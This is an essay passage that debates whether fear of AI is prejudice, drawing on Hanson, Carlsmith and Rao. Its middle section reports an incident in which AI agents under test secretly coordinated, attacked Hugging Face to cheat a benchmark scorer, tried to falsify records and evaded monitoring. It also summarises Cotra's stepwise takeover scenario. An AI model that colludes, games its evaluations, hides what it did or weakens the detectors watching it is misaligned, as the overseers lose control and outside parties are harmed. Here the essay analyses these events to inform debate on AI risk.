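Hanson accepts that causation runs both ways, since seeing differences may also lead people to other AIs. A researcher could separate the two by looking for opinions that go with dislike of AI but not with the belief about training. Whether an AI's suffering matters is a good candidate, because someone can doubt that AIs will share our values and still think it wrong to torture them. Hanson would have better evidence if people who fear AI cared less about its suffering than people who have the same doubts but do not fear it. The researcher could also show people evidence about training and see whether their other opinions about AI change along with their belief about training.

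One opinion on Hanson's list is better understood as a reason for the fear than a symptom of it. He says people who are partial to humans think human goodwill keeps the peace, whereas he credits law and competition. If goodwill is what stops most people from robbing their neighbours, a powerful being without goodwill is dangerous, however anyone feels about that being.

Hanson's readers also doubted that the cluster looks like a stereotype. One objected that people who worry about AI do not believe that AIs share an essence. They worry, this reader argued, because possible AIs vary far more than humans do, and a world run according to most possible goals would be a disaster. Another thought the worriers expected AIs to have no values at all, like "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that only copy themselves. A third pointed out that people who disagree about AI have few historical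 or scientific results to help them agree, unlike people who disagree about nuclear weapons or carbon dioxide.

Hanson's own opinions also form a cluster. He expects AIs to resemble us, expects human values to change a great deal anyway, and thinks incentives keep the peace. By his reasoning, this clustering would be evidence that he is partial to AIs, or to change. He says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified by unusual styles of thought, and that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. That seems fair, but his opponents can say the same about their own psychology. AI experts were also more worried than superforecasters, which is awkward for him because he would have to suppose that the people who know AI best are more prone to othering it.

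### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks that Hanson is right to notice a tension, and reconstructs his argument like this:

1. People who worry about AI are much more scared of future AIs than of future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
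2. In fact, neither of these things is true.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is best understood as arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith says most of the disagreement is about whether AIs would be worse than future humans. Even if they would not be, it doesn't directly follow that people who fear them are partial. People can be wrong about AIs because they misread the evidence or trusted a bad argument, which in Allport's terms would be an ordinary prejudgement. Hanson needs the clusters, or something like them, to show that partiality sustains the mistake.

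Carlsmith's most basic reply is that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murdering people, he is different from most of us, and parents can reasonably fear for their babies when he gains power. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have long mistaken ordinary differences for murderous ones, and says we should be very wary of doing so. But he argues that "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check" and that ethics has to draw lines somewhere. For example, people who think it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave are relying on a difference between the two.

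Carlsmith also denies that the people most worried about AI are prejudiced against AIs for being made of silicon. He says Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs, at least of any that can feel, unlike the many participants in the speciesism experiments who gave robots less moral weight for not being human. Carlsmith knows these people well, but he did not survey them. People who care about AI welfare can also misjudge the danger, just as someone can oppose cruelty to wolves and still exaggerate how often wolves attack people.

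An earlier Carlsmith essay in the same series describes Timothy Treadwell, a good example of concern without enough fear. Treadwell spent thirteen summers living with grizzly bears in Alaska. He loved the bears and refused to use bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to approach the bears as fellow creatures. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had treated them like people wearing bear costumes. Treadwell could have put up a fence without wronging the bears or loving them less.

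Carlsmith calls the bears "Other" in the sense of something beyond ourselves that we do not yet understand, not in the sense of an outgroup. The Other could also be a friend. He expects AIs to be harder to read than bears, because developers will have trained them to seem human and the AIs may have incentives to seem more human than they are.

This is why he thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will share many human values. Hanson's reason is that developers will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into human jobs. But fitting into a job only requires the right behaviour. A confidence trickster can fit smoothly into a rich widow's household for years because he wants her money. Hanson allows that AIs might behave strangely in unusual situations, or deceive people when they can get away with it, but he replies that humans do this too, and that we deal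 with it by testing for deception and watching more closely when conditions change. How well that works for AIs is a factual question.

Carlsmith similarly doubts Hanson's reliance on legal punishment to restrain AIs that do not care about people, because somebody has to be able to enforce the laws. If AIs come to hold most of the hard power, Carlsmith sees no guarantee that the incentives that now protect people will continue to do so.

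### Whether human descendants would be any better

Hanson also compares AI with human descendants. Even without AI, he says, our descendants would come to have very different values, grow richer and more capable than we are, and push us out of positions of power. They might deceive us or revolt. So he asks why anyone should worry more about AI descendants than about biological ones. In Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have always become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, who typically made great sacrifices for them anyway.

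A healthy man of thirty could easily rob his grandmother, but he expects to be old himself, so he has a selfish reason to support laws that protect the old. An AI doesn't have this reason to protect humans, because it will never become one. Hanson's point about later revolutions partly answers this, because an AI might fear that newer AIs would treat it as it had treated us. But this fear would restrain only an AI that cares about its own future and expects its successors to follow its example.

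Another reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that AIs would be most people's descendants in any sense. He compared this to one family, from a different ethnicity and culture, producing all of Earth's future population. Someone could object to that out of xenophobia, but also because everyone else's families would have disappeared. Hanson notes that almost everyone today owns neither AIs nor the things AIs need, and that most people might starve if AIs suddenly took over the economy and there was too little charity. He recommends insurance that would pay out if AI took most jobs.

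Hanson returned to the subject in September 2025, after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how selection or training formed a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. If this is true of AIs, it seems to be true of humans too, since natural selection formed us and our descendants will live in conditions it never prepared us for. But we have some evidence about humans of a kind we lack for advanced AIs, because parents have kept looking after their children as humans moved from foraging to farming to cities.

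Carlsmith finds the argument about descendants more interesting than the claim that AIs will be like us. He says that if human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless, even after fully understanding it, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to control the values of future humans too. Most people find that idea unpleasant, and Carlsmith admits that he does. He concedes that Hanson is right to connect it with the wish to control the values of AIs, and he thinks that people working on AI safety should feel this discomfort and take it seriously.

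Hanson says we should be glad that the ancient Greeks did not manage to set our values. Carlsmith answers that this proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. Even if we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we had not interfered. He thinks a better question is whether the Greeks would approve, on reflection, of what we became. Perhaps Aristotle would, if we could show him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson thinks that reason had only a modest influence on how values changed, so he can't easily use this answer. Hanson seems to have to say that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should take the same risk with our own descendants.

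Hanson also complains that worried people want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us". Carlsmith rejects this description when someone only influences which kind of being is created, because that doesn't change the mind of any existing being. But he admits in a footnote that present-day training does not look like creating a mind from scratch, and raises much more serious concerns about brainwashing. So someone could have good reasons to fear an AI and still wrong it while making it safe.

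### Whether AIs would act as one group

People tend to see members of an outgroup as more alike than they are, a bias psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. A football fan may know that his own team's supporters include kind people, bores and drunks, but think the other team's are all thugs.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accuses people who worry about AI of a similar mistake. Stories about an AI takeover often treat many AIs as a single agent. The commenter compares AIs with clever people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. AIs may not think of themselves as a group either, in which case an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs would have no strong reason to join them against humans.

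A conspiracy is also hard to keep secret, because anyone invited to join may report it. Suppose each AI that hears of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 700 hear of it, the chance that none reports it is 0.99^700, which is less than 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that all 700 choose independently. If they are copies of one model and would all make the same choice, the chance that none reports the plot is 99%. Copies can still behave differently when they receive different information or instructions, so the chance for copies would lie between 99% and the figure for independent choices. A researcher could estimate it by experiment.

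The reply was that the comment assumes we have many AIs reliably on our side. Without them, AIs might not form a natural coalition, but the result could "look functionally the same for us". The reply does not explain how, but AIs with separate aims might each take land, energy or money that people need, just as rival armies can ruin the same farmer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested many AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to work separately. In August, after an investigation with the research organisation Redwood Research, METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

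Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They were not after the answers. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but they believed that the scorer would notice and fail them.

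Hanson's first premise was that developers monitor their AIs closely. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an internal alert. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test. Agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence about monitoring comes mainly from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

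Hanson could answer that he said developers "usually" monitor well, and that embarrassment worked as he would expect, since OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring. But the improvement came after the attack. Most safety engineering has advanced by learning from accidents, which is tolerable when the damage can be repaired but doesn't help with an accident that nobody survives.

The attack also bears on who should pay when AI agents harm outsiders. Hugging Face neither made nor used the agents that broke into its systems. In 2023, Hanson suggested extending liability law to failures that hurt outsiders, and perhaps requiring insurance. Suppose, for example, that better isolation would cost a developer $2 million and prevent a 10% chance of an accident that costs the developer $5 million and outsiders $50 million. The isolation would save the developer only $0.5 million on average, so it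 has no financial reason to buy it. If the developer had to compensate the outsiders, the average saving would be $5.5 million, more than the isolation costs. Hanson also supported requiring developers to train AIs within secure operating systems, so somebody who shares his general outlook could still favour stricter rules after this attack.

The agents fared worst when judged by his premise about coordination. More than 50 of them had posted messages within a few hours of the first message, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy in which a lead agent assigned jobs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others.

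Suppose that an agent can give up a task it would certainly have passed, and that doing so makes 100 others each five percentage points more likely to pass. The group would gain five passes on average and lose one, but economists would expect a selfish agent to leave the sacrifice to somebody else. This free-rider problem is one reason revolutions are hard to organise. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that the agents in the attack did not free ride, and that they often pressed one another into such sacrifices. Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls this selflessness part of the scariest thing about the attack in *Import AI 471*, and says that he now worries more about humans losing a conflict with machines.

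Still, cooperating was easier for these agents than for revolutionaries, because they had similar tasks and wanted the same information. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, with roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies, working for owners with opposed interests, would cooperate. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cited an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another reader wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it.

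So the commenter on Carlsmith's essay may have been right that being AIs will not give AIs a reason to unite. These agents shared the goal of passing a test. But the person who replied to him also had a point, because the attack on Hugging Face would have been the same if the agents had thought of themselves as a people.

The investigators found little sign of hostility to humans. Greenblatt says that the agents rarely seemed motivated even to deceive humans, although they tried to falsify records that a human might read. Their target was the scorer, and iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* adds that the check they spent days trying to get around did not exist. It also reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, which is a reason for caution about the findings.

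The attack wasn't a takeover either, but Cotra says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to one. She describes how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of later models.
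4. Governments and armies come to depend on those models, and the agents can then seize power.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret because there is no scale for progress towards a takeover, and the remaining steps may be much harder than anything the agents did in July. But Cotra also makes a testable prediction that leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. She also lists five things she had wrong before the investigation, including her assumption that the agents wanted to steal answers, and people protecting a prejudice do not usually publish such a list.

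A commenter on her post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may only have been trying very hard to finish the task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That may well be correct, but it is not very reassuring, because it is close to the mechanism Wiener took from "The Monkey's Paw". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions later attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. None did significant damage, though the organisation warns against counting on that in future.

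### Fear of ghosts

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, the writer Venkatesh Rao dismisses special fears of AI for a different reason. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, such as misread X-rays, drones that kill efficiently, and software updates that disable a whole fleet of cars. But he thinks fearing a superintelligent AI with its own intentions makes no more sense than fearing ghosts or hell.

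Rao thinks people come to fear advanced AI by taking traits they find in themselves, such as intelligence, consciousness and intention, and imagining "super" versions of them in a machine. In his view, these words have a clear meaning only when there is something it is like to be the thing in question, as there presumably is for a bat. He thinks a body and a position in the world could give a machine such experience. Because GPT-3 learned from a heap of internet text, he concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and so nothing for the "super" traits to belong to. He doesn't treat measured performance as a reason for fear, since even a printed bus timetable, in a sense, lists a thousand moves ahead and nobody fears it.

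Hanson and Rao both reject the fear but explain it in nearly opposite ways. Hanson argues that people make too much of how AIs differ from us, while Rao argues that they treat AIs as if they were enlarged human beings. Each could be right about different people, but someone who wants to dismiss the fear in general can't simply combine the two explanations.

Rao's argument has a gap between its claims about experience and its conclusion about danger. A machine can choose actions that serve a goal, and do harm in the process, whether or not it experiences anything. Hugging Face could tell that the agents had broken in without knowing what it was like to be one of them.

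Rao could reply, with good reason, that the attack was an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and monitoring. But if ordinary risks include agents that organise themselves and tamper with the records of what they did, they include much of what worried people have been describing. Rao compares these people to sailors who arm themselves against dragons, and allows that a spear meant for a dragon may work on a shark by accident. If they described the danger correctly and only got its name wrong, they deserve more credit than Rao gives them.

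A reader asked Rao whether he thought that nobody would ever build capable AIs with robot bodies, that such AIs would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. Rao's essay does describe how somemight try to build an AI with experiences and superhuman traits, by training it on rich sensory data from a world it can act in. He puts the probability that this would lead to a special alignment problem at about the same as that of discovering that ghosts are real. But engineers can train a robot and observe what it does, so evidence could overturn his forecast.
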